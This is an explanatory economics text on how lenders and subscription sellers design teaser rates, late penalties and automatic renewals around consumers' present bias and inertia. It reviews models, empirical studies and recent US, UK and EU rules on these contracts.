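A lender offering a teaser rate gains when a borrower repays later than she planned. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) ask what contract a lender would write for such a borrower if it could choose every term.

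In their model, she borrows c at date 0 and repays q at date 1 and r at date 2. Repaying x dollars causes her k(x) of hardship, and each further dollar hurts more than the last. At date 0 she values the loan at

c − k(q) − k(r)

At date 1, when she decides how to repay, she minimizes k(q) + βk(r). Her present bias affects only this second decision. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that the loan is for something she will enjoy later, such as a house repair, so she isn't borrowing too much merely because she wants the money now. They also assume that lenders can raise money at no interest, nobody defaults, and she can deal with only one lender.

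Suppose k(x) = x²/200 and β = 0.8. The best loan by the borrower's long-run preferences is $200, repaid in two instalments of $100. It is worth 200 − 50 − 50 = 100 to her. If she is sophisticated, competing lenders will offer her this loan, with no option to change the repayment schedule.

Now suppose she is very slightly naive, with β̂ = 0.81. A lender offers her $225 and two ways to repay it:

- $150 at date 1 and nothing more.
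- $100 at date 1 and $125 at date 2.

Under the first schedule, she would repay $75 less than she borrowed and suffer a hardship of 112.5. She expects the second schedule to feel slightly worse at date 1, at 50 + 0.81 × 78.1 = 113.3, so she is confident she will take the first. She therefore values the loan at 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 and prefers it to the $200 loan.

At date 1, the second schedule feels to her like 50 + 0.8 × 78.1 = 112.5. She is indifferent between the two schedules, so the lender can get her to choose the second by lowering its repayments by a cent. She repays $225, and the lender breaks even. By her long-run preferences, the loan was worth only 225 − 50 − 78.1 = 96.9, less than the plain loan she turned down.

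### Why a small mistake costs as much as a large one

The lender chooses these amounts to maximise q + r − c, its profit on the schedule she will actually follow, subject to two constraints. The schedule she expects to follow must make the loan attractive at date 0, and the schedule she will actually follow must be at least as attractive to her at date 1 as the one she expected.

The lender puts the whole of the expected repayment at date 1. At date 0 she weighs the hardship of the two dates equally, so she doesn't mind. But at date 1 she discounts hardship at date 2, so a schedule that is all due at once is the one she will most want to escape. If q̂ is that single repayment, the most the lender can make her pay by the other route satisfies k(q̂) = k(q) + βk(r). She accepts a loan of c if c − k(q̂) is at least u, the value she sees in her best alternative. Putting these together, the lender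 maximises

q + r − k(q) − βk(r) − u

so k′(q) = 1 and βk′(r) = 1. In the example these give q = 100 and r = 100/β.

Her predicted bias, β̂, doesn't appear in this solution. Any β̂ above β is enough to make her believe she will keep to the cheap schedule, so the loan does the same harm to someone with β̂ = 0.81 as to someone with β̂ = 1. In the example, the long-run loss compared with the sophisticated borrower's contract is 50(1/β − 1)², which depends heavily on β.

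| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $225 | $300 |
| Repayments she expects | $150, then $0 | $173, then $0 |
| Repayments she makes | $100, then $125 | $100, then $200 |
| Value she expects from the loan | 112.5 | 150 |
| Long-run value she gets | 96.9 | 50 |
| Long-run value if she were sophisticated | 100 | 100 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi stress that small mistakes about oneself can have large effects. This is true in the example when β = 0.5, where any overconfidence destroys half the value of the loan. At Shui's estimate of β, about 0.8, it destroys only about 3%, though a different hardship function would give a different figure.

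Competition doesn't prevent the loss, because the customer would turn down an honest lender's loan worth 100 for one that appears to be worth 112.5. A monopolist would use the same two repayment schedules but lend her only $112.50, leaving her 15.6 worse off than if she had never borrowed. Competing lenders return the monopolist's profit to her as a larger loan. She still borrows too much and repays it too late, but she is better off than with no loan unless β is below about 0.41. With competition, then, she suffers a long-run loss rather than a sure loss, and only if she has present bias as well as a wrong forecast. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if she had no present bias but misjudged how painful repayment would be, competing lenders would leave her with the best possible loan.

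The borrower loses less if she is unsure how much self-control she will have. With β̂ = 0.81 she is certain of something false, and most people are probably less certain. If she thinks there is an even chance that her self-control will be no better than it really is, her loss in the example with β = 0.5 falls from 50 to about 5.6. Heidhues and Kőszegi show more generally that her loss depends on the probability she puts on having more self-control than she will. If she expects to have less, she loses nothing, because a lender can't make a loan look better by persuading her that she will repay it late.

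The lender also doesn't need to know how confident each customer is. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of someone buying a television on store credit that is free for six months. A more expensive set comes with a better deal but is harder to pay off in time, so she picks the best one she believes she can just manage. If she is even slightly overconfident, she will miss the deadline.

When the paper was written, many real contracts had a similar structure. Most American credit cards charged no interest to a customer who cleared her balance within the month, but if she left even $1 unpaid, she owed interest on everything she had bought. Interest-free store credit often worked the same way, charging interest from the date of purchase to anyone who finished paying late. Many subprime mortgages began with low payments that soon rose beyond what the borrower could afford, which pushed her to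 refinance. Just over half of them carried a penalty for repaying early.

### Limiting the penalties

Suppose a regulator allows lenders to charge for late repayment, but only at a single interest rate on the amount the borrower defers. A sophisticated borrower with β = 0.8 would want a rate of 25%. At date 1 she gives later hardship only 0.8 of its proper weight, and repaying $1.25 for each dollar deferred exactly offsets this. She borrows $200 and repays $100 twice, as before.

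A slightly naive borrower would now make only a small mistake. She can defer a few dollars for a small charge, so she can't jump from one repayment schedule to a completely different one. In the example, even a fully naive borrower does well. With β = 0.8, she borrows about $202 and the loan is worth almost exactly 100 to her. With β = 0.5, it is worth about 98, compared with 50 when lenders can write any contract. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that the limit helps borrowers who are not too naive. They don't prove that it helps everyone, since a very naive borrower may badly misjudge even a simple loan.

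This rule reduces lending, from $225 to about $202 in the example. Opponents of the American reforms of 2008 and 2009 warned that credit would shrink. Those reforms restricted prepayment penalties on expensive mortgages, stopped card companies from charging interest on the part of a balance that a customer had paid on time, and required late fees to be "reasonable and proportional". Heidhues and Kőszegi think the opponents may have been right that credit would shrink, but in their model the reduction is a benefit, because people had been borrowing too much.

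The case for the limit is weaker if lenders can't tell who is naive. Sophisticated borrowers then take the same contract as naive ones and keep to the cheap repayment schedule, which naive borrowers' penalties pay for, so the limit makes sophisticated borrowers worse off. It still raises total welfare if the naive borrowers are only slightly naive. But every borrower in the model believes she is sophisticated, so all of them would vote against the limit, including those it would protect.

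An interest-rate cap is a cruder remedy. For some common hardship functions, including the one in the example, Heidhues and Kőszegi show that overconfident borrowers would do better under a simple contract with the rate capped at zero than with no regulation. But a cap also removes the high rate that a sophisticated borrower wants as a restraint.

### Who receives these terms, and who breaks their plans

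If lenders design contracts around borrowers' mistakes, we would expect them to target the people most likely to make those mistakes. Ru and Schoar (2016), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, examined card offers mailed to American households. Issuers tended to offer less-educated people back-loaded terms, with low introductory rates and high late and over-limit fees. They sent cards with air miles mainly to the most educated people, and relied much less on such fees for those cards.

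This is evidence about what the issuers believed would be profitable, and it fits Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. But it is equally consistent with less-educated customers being less likely to read the small print. A customer who has never noticed the late fee may still have an accurate view of her own self-control.

*Sticking to Your Plan* (Kuchler and Pagel, 2021) studies borrowers, using bank and card records from an online service that helps people pay off debt. Users set their own repayment plans, and many failed to keep to them. To separate present bias from bad luck, Kuchler and Pagel measured how much each person's spending rose when a paycheck arrived, which in their model reflects short-run impatience. In the model, this rise depends on how much money a person has available only if she is aware of her impatience. They used this to classify users as sophisticated (aware of their impatience)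 or naive (unaware of it), so the classification depends on the model being right. The results are also hard to generalise, since most people who signed up for help with their debts presumably knew they had a problem.

### Payday borrowers who see it coming

Payday loans look like an even clearer case of naivety. A typical one costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%, and in 2011–12 customers reborrowed more than 80% of the loans within 30 days, according to figures in Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021). Someone who borrows $100 and renews the loan three times pays $60 to keep the money for eight weeks. Presumably she didn't plan to. Skiba and Tobacman, whom Heidhues and Kőszegi cite, found that most payday borrowers eventually defaulted on a loan after paying a lot to keep it going, and calculated that only partial naivety could explain why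 they delayed defaulting at such cost.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* by comparing borrowers' estimates of how likely they were to borrow again with whether they did. They worked with a large payday lender to recruit 1,205 customers at 41 branches in Indiana (J-PAL, *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*).

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* found that the least experienced quarter of the customers underestimated their future borrowing, while the other three quarters were right on average. The paper also surveyed 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics, who had expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic about getting out of debt.

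The finding deserves a lot of weight because Allcott and colleagues asked people about their plans directly, while Shui had to infer them from which card people accepted, and Skiba and Tobacman from defaults. If naivety were a general feature of people who borrow at high rates, it should have shown up here, where reborrowing is so common and so expensive, but most of these customers showed no sign of it.

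The borrowers did show present bias, though. Allcott and colleagues measured how much borrowers valued an incentive to stay out of debt, much as Carrera and colleagues measured the value of an incentive for gym members. Borrowers would pay a significant premium for it, which implies that they saw themselves as inconsistent and wanted help. In Carrera and colleagues' comparison, the borrowers recognised 88% of their bias, far more than the gym members did.

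Experience may explain the difference. A payday borrower faces the same decision every two weeks and pays $15 per $100 each time she gets it wrong, which is probably harder to forget than a missed workout. But the study compared customers with more and less experience, so it can't show that any of them learned. The optimists may have been more likely to stop borrowing, which would leave mostly realists in the experienced group. Borrowers who nearly always borrow again may also find it easier to predict that they will.

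Customers who were right on average may also have made many individual errors, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, these errors don't cancel, because lenders can exploit the optimists and the pessimists gain nothing. Even the small gap between these customers' β of 0.74 and β̂ of 0.77 could trap a borrower who was certain of her forecast. But the trap needs a large penalty for a small delay. A payday customer who can renew part of her loan for $15 per $100 pays a very high price, but it rises in proportion to the amount she renews. The study is therefore strong evidence that experienced payday borrowers aren't generally naive, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to them under a more exploitative contract.

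Americans borrowed $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, according to the earlier draft *Are High Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020). Whether borrowers know what they are getting into also changes the argument about regulation. If they do, a ban mostly takes away something they need. In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off than they are under existing rules. Limits on repeat borrowing might help, because even borrowers who expect to renew a loan can want someone to stop them. Such limits could get them to repay as quickly as their long-run preferences favor.

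### The same penalties without any inconsistency

Heidhues and Kőszegi argued that lenders would offer rational, consistent borrowers nearly the opposite contract. If these borrowers didn't know at signing whether they could repay early, lenders would sell them a loan that, like a business-class ticket, is expensive but free to change. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, show that this depends on what borrowers are uncertain about. In their model, borrowers are uncertain about how patient they will be in the future.

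In their model, the borrower draws a new discount factor each period, say 0.4 with probability ¾ and 0.9 with probability ¼. If she can have 50 units of utility now or 100 next period, she takes the 50 three times out of four, because with a factor of 0.4 she values the 100 at only 40. If both payoffs are in the future, she doesn't yet know which factor she will draw, so she uses the average of 0.525 and always prefers the 100. She isn't dynamically inconsistent by the definition used so far, although her choices look like present bias. When she later takes the 50, she has learned how patient she is that day and is doing what she always planned to do in that event.

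Competing lenders nevertheless penalise the borrower for repaying late. When she signs, she cares most about the periods in which she will be patient, because a high discount factor gives more weight to everything that comes after it. Lenders therefore compete by offering good terms for those periods. To stop her from claiming these terms when she is impatient, they make her wait for the benefit. When she is impatient, she takes her money sooner on worse terms. In a numerical example with two equally likely discount factors, 1 and 0.5, drawing the lower one reduces the value of what she receives from then on by 13%, measured at the lender's interest rate.

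This can happen even if the borrower has no mistaken beliefs. Chatterjee and Garrett also consider a borrower who overestimates how often she will be patient. As she becomes certain that she will always be patient, her behaviour approaches that of the fully naive borrower in earlier models.

The two accounts lead to different views of the same late fee. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the borrower repays too late, and limiting penalties would help her. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, she tends to put off consumption too long, given how impatient she has turned out to be. If her beliefs are correct, she already has the best contract that lenders can afford without knowing how patient she is, so a regulator who also doesn't know this can't improve on the contract.

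The fact that lenders charge for late repayment doesn't distinguish between these accounts, but the size of the charge helps a little. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, if patience can take many values, lenders worsen the terms gradually as the borrower defers more. A card that charges interest on a whole month's shopping because $1 was left unpaid looks more like Heidhues and Kőszegi's contract, although a model with only two or three levels of patience can also produce jumps in the charge.

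Forecasts are more informative. A borrower with random patience and correct beliefs will sometimes repay later than she predicted and sometimes earlier, and over many due dates her errors should average out. A naive borrower should tend to repay later than she predicted. Shui's experiment can't distinguish the two, because it contains no stated forecasts and because the consistent borrowers in her model have fixed patience. Kuchler and Pagel's users did state their plans, and many fell short of them, but a plan may be a target rather than a prediction.

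Forecasts alone would still not distinguish a sophisticated borrower from one whose patience varies at random, since both can predict their own behavior correctly. But only the sophisticated borrower has a reason to pay extra for an incentive to repay sooner, because the borrower with random patience approves in advance of whatever she will later choose. The experienced payday customers forecast correctly on average, which is evidence against naivety. Borrowers in that study also paid a premium for the incentive, which is evidence against random patience with consistent preferences. The gym members' general liking for incentives is a reason for some caution in reading that premium as demand for restraint. Card customers with teaser rates may well be different. An issuer could ask them at sign-up how much they expect to owe when the low rate ends, and what they would pay for a bonus that depended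 on owing nothing.

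## Subscriptions and automatic renewal

A free trial works like a teaser rate. The customer pays little or nothing for a few weeks, then pays full price unless she cancels. Because the subscription renews automatically, the seller profits if she does nothing, whereas a bank profits from a teaser rate only if she keeps borrowing.

A customer shows inertia when she keeps a contract she would not choose today, whatever the cause. Someone who pays $15 a month for a streaming service she has stopped watching may mean to cancel and keep putting it off, as a naive agent with present bias would. Or she may have forgotten that she subscribes, or decided that cancelling is more trouble than it's worth. The seller earns the same $15 in each case, but only the procrastinator is dynamically inconsistent.

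### What happens when a card expires

Most subscribers never have to say whether they still want a service, so it is hard to tell how many pay for it only through inertia. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found a moment when subscribers do have to decide. When a payment card expires or is lost, the replacement has a new expiry date and security code, which the subscriber usually has to give the seller to keep her subscription. If she does nothing that month, the subscription ends. A card's expiry date has no obvious connection with how much she likes the service, so if more people leave in that month than in the months around it, the extra leavers would probably have gone on paying otherwise.

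The researchers used records from a large American card network for 2017 to 2021 to study ten subscription services, which they cannot name, in fields including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, choosing accounts that received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month for two months around a card replacement. The researchers couldn't identify the exact month of replacement, so the real jump was probably sharper. The jump appeared at all ten services and was about as large after 18 months as after 6.

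Some people might have moved the subscription to a different card instead of cancelling. But spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its earlier level, so most people seem to have kept using the account as before. About a fifth of the accounts that dropped a service for two months or more resumed it within the study period, which suggests some lapses were accidental.

### Two models of the same jump

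To work out what inertia is worth to a seller, Einav and colleagues let v stand for the monthly value of the service to a subscriber, minus its price. It starts above zero and then drifts:

v_t = ρ × v_(t−1) + ε_t

Here ε is a random shock that averages zero, and ρ, which is close to 1 at most of the services, determines how long a change in taste lasts. A subscriber with no inertia would leave as soon as v fell below zero.

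The researchers considered two reasons a subscriber might stay. In the inattention model, she looks at the subscription in any month with probability λ and otherwise lets it renew. In the switching-cost model, she is always attentive, but cancelling takes effort that is equivalent to losing κ. When her card expires, she has to make the same effort to stay subscribed.

| She keeps the subscription if | Ordinary month | Month with a new card |
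|---|---|---|
| Inattention model | she doesn't look, or v > 0 | v > 0 |
| Switching-cost model | v > −κ | v > κ |

The average estimate of λ is 0.18, which means a subscriber makes a real decision about once every five or six months. The estimates range from 0.05 to 0.50 across the services.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of renewals with and without inertia, starting with the same subscribers. Inertia raises revenue by an average of 87% in the inattention model (14% to 230% across services) and 120% in the switching-cost model (17% to 259%). At the service with the largest effect, subscribers in the inattention model stay for about 14 months, but would stay for only 4 if they reconsidered every month.

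Neither model includes β, and a present-biased subscriber could produce the same jump. She would put off cancelling in ordinary months, then put off entering the new number when her card expired. The card records also can't separate the two causes in the models, inattention and switching costs. Both models fit about equally well at half of the services, and the inattention model fits a little better at the others. Both estimates come largely from the size of the same jump, so the services where one model implies that subscribers rarely pay attention are also those where the other implies high switching costs.

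Both models also assume that people gave no thought to future renewals when they signed up, so the revenue figures can't show whether anyone was naive.

Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average person spent more than three times her first guess. Some of the estimated switching costs are also implausibly large. At three services, they are at least three times the average net value of a month's service to new subscribers.

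Inertia was stronger among the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive form of borrowing. The researchers treat taking a cash advance as a sign of low financial sophistication, which fits with inattention. But we might also expect present-biased people to take cash advances.

### A charge due tomorrow

The timing of payments helps to separate procrastination from forgetting. Suppose that cancelling takes an effort of c, which the customer feels today, and that each day of delay costs her d, which she pays later. A naive agent, who expects to cancel tomorrow if she doesn't today, puts it off if

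c > β(c + d), which is the same as c > βd / (1 − β)

With β = 0.8, the right-hand side is 4d. If delay costs $0.50 a day, she puts off any cancellation that takes more than $2 of effort. If cancelling takes $2.10 of effort, leaving it until tomorrow feels like 0.8 × (2.10 + 0.50) = $2.08, so she waits. After two months of waiting, she has lost $30 to put off $2.10 of effort.

But most subscriptions don't charge by the day. Suppose the next $15 payment is due tomorrow and she can avoid it only by cancelling today. Waiting would feel like losing 0.8 × (2.10 + 15) = $13.68, which is more than the $2.10 of effort it takes to cancel today, so she cancels. She would wait only if the effort exceeded $60, or about $18 if β were 0.55, the estimate for Carrera and colleagues' gym members.

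Earlier in the month, waiting costs her nothing, so a procrastinator may well put off cancelling until the last day. But if she knows the date and can cancel in a few minutes, she should do it then. If she keeps paying month after month, forgetting or inattention is a better explanation than present bias alone. Present bias is also a weaker explanation for gym members cancelling late, because the calculation that predicted long delays used a saving of $1 a day instead of a fee charged all at once. A naive member with β = 0.7 who knew that a $70 fee was due tomorrow would put off cancelling only if she found cancelling worse than losing about $163.

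The inference holds only for small hassles. If a seller makes customers telephone during working hours and argue with a salesperson, some of them might be willing to pay $60 to avoid the call. Present bias can also make forgetting more likely to lead to another month's charge. Suppose a customer has a one-in-ten chance of forgetting to cancel on any given day. If she starts trying a week before the deadline, she will almost certainly cancel in time, but if she leaves it until the last day, she has a one-in-ten chance of paying for another month.

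People can also misjudge their own attention. Johnen (2019), in *Automatic‐renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia*, studies customers who overestimate how likely they are to make an active decision when their contract comes up for renewal. Like naive agents, they sign up with a false belief about how they will behave later, but they needn't be present-biased.

### Readers who foresaw their inertia

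Card records include only people who signed up, so they can't show how many others stayed away because they expected to forget to cancel. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) studied people who were still deciding whether to sign up. They worked with a large European newspaper that randomly varied the trial it offered to about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall in the summer of 2018.

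Some readers saw a trial that would turn into a paid subscription unless they cancelled, while others saw one that would end unless they renewed it. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. The sign-up steps were the same for both kinds of trial, except that a technical error let people in one group skip the payment details. The researchers left that group out of their main analysis.

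| Period | Effect of offering automatic renewal |
|---|---|
| Trial period | 35% fewer readers subscribed |
| First months after the trial | 20–38% more days of subscription |
| From about a year after the trial | Fewer days of subscription |
| Whole period, including the trial | 23% fewer readers ever subscribed |

These are large relative changes in small numbers, since only about 0.3% of the readers subscribed during the trial period. The figures cover every kind of subscription to the newspaper, including those of readers who turned down the trial and chose something else. Miller and colleagues reported smaller effects in their 2023 draft, with 24% fewer subscriptions and 10% fewer subscribers over two years.

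The extra subscriptions after the trial were mostly unwanted. Among people still subscribed after a two-week, €0.99 trial, more than half of those with automatic renewal didn't visit the website in the next two weeks, compared with 9% of those who had actively renewed. The groups were small, at 85 and 75 people.

Miller and colleagues fitted a model in which some readers always cancel when they want to, while others are inert and have a fixed chance of failing to cancel each month. They estimate that 46% of readers are inert and that their monthly chance of failing is 85%. Suppose an inert reader takes the free trial and plans to leave when it ends. On average she will pay for another 0.85 / (1 − 0.85) = 5.7 months, or about €175 in total. If she knows this, the trial is a bad deal unless those months are worth a lot to her.

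According to the model, about 92% of inert readers knew they were inert. The estimate ranges from 83% to 92%, depending on which subscribers the researchers include. So about 42% of all readers were both inert and aware of it, which is enough to account for the drop in take-up.

Miller and colleagues call this foresight sophistication, but it differs from the sophistication in earlier examples. Their readers foresaw that they would fail to cancel, but that failure could come from forgetting, reluctance to think about the decision, or present bias. The researchers find most support for inattention. The estimated effort of cancelling, equivalent to about €0.22, also makes simple procrastination unlikely. With β = 0.8 and a €19.99 charge due the next day, a naive reader would wait only if cancelling took more than about €80 of effort. However, the €0.22 estimate is so low partly because the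 model can attribute most failures to cancel to inaction.

The model also assumes that an inert reader either foresees her inertia perfectly or expects none. Someone who expects a 40% chance of failing to act when the real chance is 85% has to count as one or the other. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study recognised only about a third of their bias on average, so this in-between group may be large. The experiment did not directly measure what readers expected, and its data could not identify partial naivety.

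Some readers may have turned the offer down because they disliked it. Readers who had seen the automatic-renewal offer were still less likely to subscribe more than a year later, when everyone faced the same contracts. Those who did subscribe by then tended to be heavier users, which could mean that some people who valued the newspaper had stayed away. Miller and colleagues call this dislike "spite" and estimate it at only about €0.03 a month, too little to explain the drop in take-up. But they measure it mainly from behaviour long after the offer. If readers' annoyance had faded by then, Miller and colleagues may have attributed some of it to foresight.

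Even with these doubts, the fall in take-up is hard to explain if most readers were naive. A reader who was sure she would cancel on time would have had little reason to prefer the trial that ended by itself. Gym membership records aren't evidence against this, because they leave out anyone who didn't join for fear of failing to cancel. In the newspaper experiment, readers who didn't foresee their own inertia were up to five times as common among those who took the automatic-renewal trial as among readers in general.

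### What inertia is worth once people can stay away

Looking only at paying subscribers can make automatic renewal seem far more profitable than it is. The rate at which people took a trial and then paid for at least a month was thirteen times as high with automatic renewal as without it. But fewer people took the trial that renewed automatically, and many who turned down the trial that ended automatically later subscribed in another way.

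This qualifies the finding that inertia roughly doubles revenue. If automatic renewal put off 35% of potential subscribers at the ten American services, as it did at the newspaper, each remaining subscriber would have to bring in at least 54% more to make up for the loss (0.65 × 1.54 ≈ 1). In the inattention model, six of the ten services clear that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because people may worry less about forgetting a $10 streaming service than a €35 newspaper. On the other hand, the people who stay away are probably those who would have overpaid most, so losing them may cost the seller more than this calculation suggests.

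Automatic renewal brought the newspaper about 2.5 cents more per reader over the study period, compared with average revenue of 29 cents. The gain was clear in the first months but no longer statistically significant by month 16. A manager judged on this year's revenue might well choose automatic renewal, while one who cared about the number of readers would not.

A publisher would profit more if it could show the automatic-renewal offer only to people who don't foresee their inertia. Miller and colleagues tested whether readers' earlier browsing could identify these people. Browsing predicted fairly well how much a reader would value the newspaper, but predicting who lacked foresight did little to improve the choice of offer. This publisher couldn't easily single out the readers it could exploit, at least with the information it had.

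### When automatic renewal helps the customer

Automatic renewal also suits people who want to keep a service without thinking about it each month. National Law Review's *FTC Advancing Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as crediting these contracts with "lowering transaction costs and ensuring consumers receive uninterrupted service". He adds that difficult cancellation processes remain a problem.

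Suppose a service costs $15 a month and half of its customers overlook any given renewal date. Some customers value it at $25, and others no longer use it. If subscriptions end by default, a customer who wants the service and misses the date loses $10 of benefit. If subscriptions renew by default, a customer who doesn't want the service and misses the date loses $15. Automatic renewal is better for customers as a group if more than 60% of them still want the service.

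This makes the two mistakes look more alike than they usually are. A reader whose newspaper subscription has lapsed finds out the next time she tries to open an article, and can renew with a click. Someone who is paying for a newspaper she never reads gets no such prompt. The argument for ending subscriptions by default is therefore strongest for things people use often and would quickly notice losing, and weakest for a home alarm or a backup service, where a customer may discover the lapse only after a burglary or a broken disk.

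In *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision*, Ericson points out that practical and psychological obstacles both keep customers from leaving when contracts renew by default, but have different effects when contracts end by default. A customer who finds renewing a nuisance will still do it if she values the service enough, but one who overlooks the date may lose a service worth far more to her than the trouble of renewing.

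### What the law requires

American regulators call these contracts "negative options" because the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the court found the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects.

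The FTC started again in March 2026 with an advance notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), in which it asked the public whether the existing rule needed changing. The notice is an early step and creates no new duties for sellers. The existing rule covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and then sends it unless the customer declines, so it doesn't apply to ordinary subscriptions.

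The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still requires online sellers to disclose the important terms, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) counts at least five new subscription cases that the FTC brought under this law and others between the start of 2025 and March 2026.

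Many of the more detailed requirements come from the states. More than 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). New York City has also adopted a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. It takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

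The UK plans to go further from 1 January 2027. The government set out the details in a draft of *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*. Legal 500's *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027* (2026) describes the main duties for contracts signed from that date:

- Sellers must send a reminder before a free or cheap trial ends, every six months on a monthly contract, and before an annual contract renews.
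- Customers have 14 days to cancel after signing up, and another 14 days after a trial turns into a full-price plan or an annual plan renews.
- Customers must be able to end the contract without taking any step that isn't reasonably necessary.

There are exceptions, including utilities, healthcare, financial products and some charitable memberships.

In the European Union, customers who buy online generally have 14 days to withdraw from the contract. Directive 2023/2673 requires sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their website or app from 19 June 2026. This would help someone who regrets signing up last week, but it doesn't let her cancel after a year of unwanted renewals. The rules on cancelling that late depend largely on the country.

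Easier cancellation and reminders address different problems. The procrastinator in the earlier example, who loses $0.50 a day, would cancel today if the effort fell from $2.10 to $1.90. A customer who has forgotten her subscription won't cancel however easy it is, but a reminder may prompt her to. The 14-day cancellation period after a trial becomes a paid subscription gives her another chance to cancel once she has seen the charge.

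Einav and colleagues simulated a stricter rule, under which a subscription ends every six months unless the customer renews it. They estimate that it would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inertia in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model. The British rules require a reminder every six months, but the subscription continues if the customer ignores it. Such a reminder would work just as well as the stricter rule in the inattention model if everyone read it, but it would have no effect in the switching-cost model, because subscribers already know what they are paying for.

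The British government estimates that people spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, and that ending one would save an average of £14 a month, as Mann (2026) reports in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*. These figures imply about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the 155 million in the country. The rules may solve only part of this problem.

The newspaper experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of a rule, because a law against converting trials automatically would give every reader the trial that ends by itself. At that newspaper, such a law would probably have increased the number of subscribers and cost the publisher little revenue over 20 months. But the experiment changed only one publisher's offers. If a law applied to all publishers, some might raise prices or stop offering free trials.

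## When competition and long contracts protect the customer

Many newspaper readers who would have failed to cancel protected themselves by turning down the trial. A customer who doesn't foresee her own behaviour can't protect herself this way, but she may still avoid harm if sellers compete for her. In Laibson's example, someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life values it at $10 million, yet she pays the ordinary price because any grocer who asked for more would lose her to a competitor. If she believes that only one farm's apples will save her, that farmer can use her mistake to charge her more.

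The theorem against money pumps in competitive markets applies the same idea to present bias, but only for simple trades at known prices. Real contracts contain fees, options and long terms. Under such contracts, whether a dynamically inconsistent customer loses anything depends on whether she mispredicts her own behaviour and how quickly she learns. It also depends on whether sellers know she mispredicts it, whether they have market power or can hide terms, and whether she can deal with several of them at once.

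A competing seller has little ability to exploit a sophisticated customer, who correctly forecasts her own behavior. She may still suffer a long-run loss, as the one with the cinema coupon did, but no seller can attract her with cheap terms she will fail to use.

### Fees that competition leaves in place

Competition protects customers less when they don't see the whole price. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, study firms that hide the price of an extra from customers, some of whom don't think about the extra when they choose a firm. These customers needn't be present-biased, since they are naive about a price rather than about their own future behavior.

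Suppose a bank account costs $100 to supply. Half the customers are naive and pay a $90 fee, say for letting their balance fall below a minimum. The other half expect the fee and avoid it by moving money around in time, which takes $20 worth of effort. Fees therefore average $45 per customer, and competition pushes the price of an account down to $55.

| | Price | Fee | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
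| Naive customer | $55 | $90 | $0 | $145 |
| Sophisticated customer | $55 | $0 | $20 | $75 |
| Customer of an honest rival | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The honest rival charges $100 and no fees. Naive customers compare its $100 with the old bank's $55 and stay where they are. If the rival advertises the truth about the old bank's fee, the customers who understand the advertisement become sophisticated. They then do best by staying with the old bank and avoiding the fee, for a total of $75, so the rival gains no customers. The old bank loses $45 on each sophisticated customer, so it has no reason to educate its customers either. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

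The trap works only if enough customers are naive. A bank could instead charge a $20 fee, which every customer would pay because avoiding it would take $20 worth of effort. Only naive customers pay the $90 fee, so it brings in more money only if they make up more than about 22% of customers. Below that share, banks charge $80 for the account and $20 for the extra, so everyone pays $100, and banks have no reason to hide either price.

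Education that reaches only some customers can therefore hurt the others. If a campaign reduced the naive share from 50% to 30%, average fee income would fall to $27 and the price of an account would rise to $73, so each remaining naive customer would pay $163. In this example, a legal cap on the fee below $40 would work better, because banks would then earn more from the $20 fee that everybody pays.

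A present-biased customer who knows about the fee, and knows that she will incur it, will usually make the effort to avoid it. The effort comes now and the fee later, so she makes the effort if 20 is less than β × 90, which holds for any β above 0.22. But she may read the terms carefully and still wrongly expect to keep her balance above the minimum, and an advertisement about the fee won't correct that mistake.

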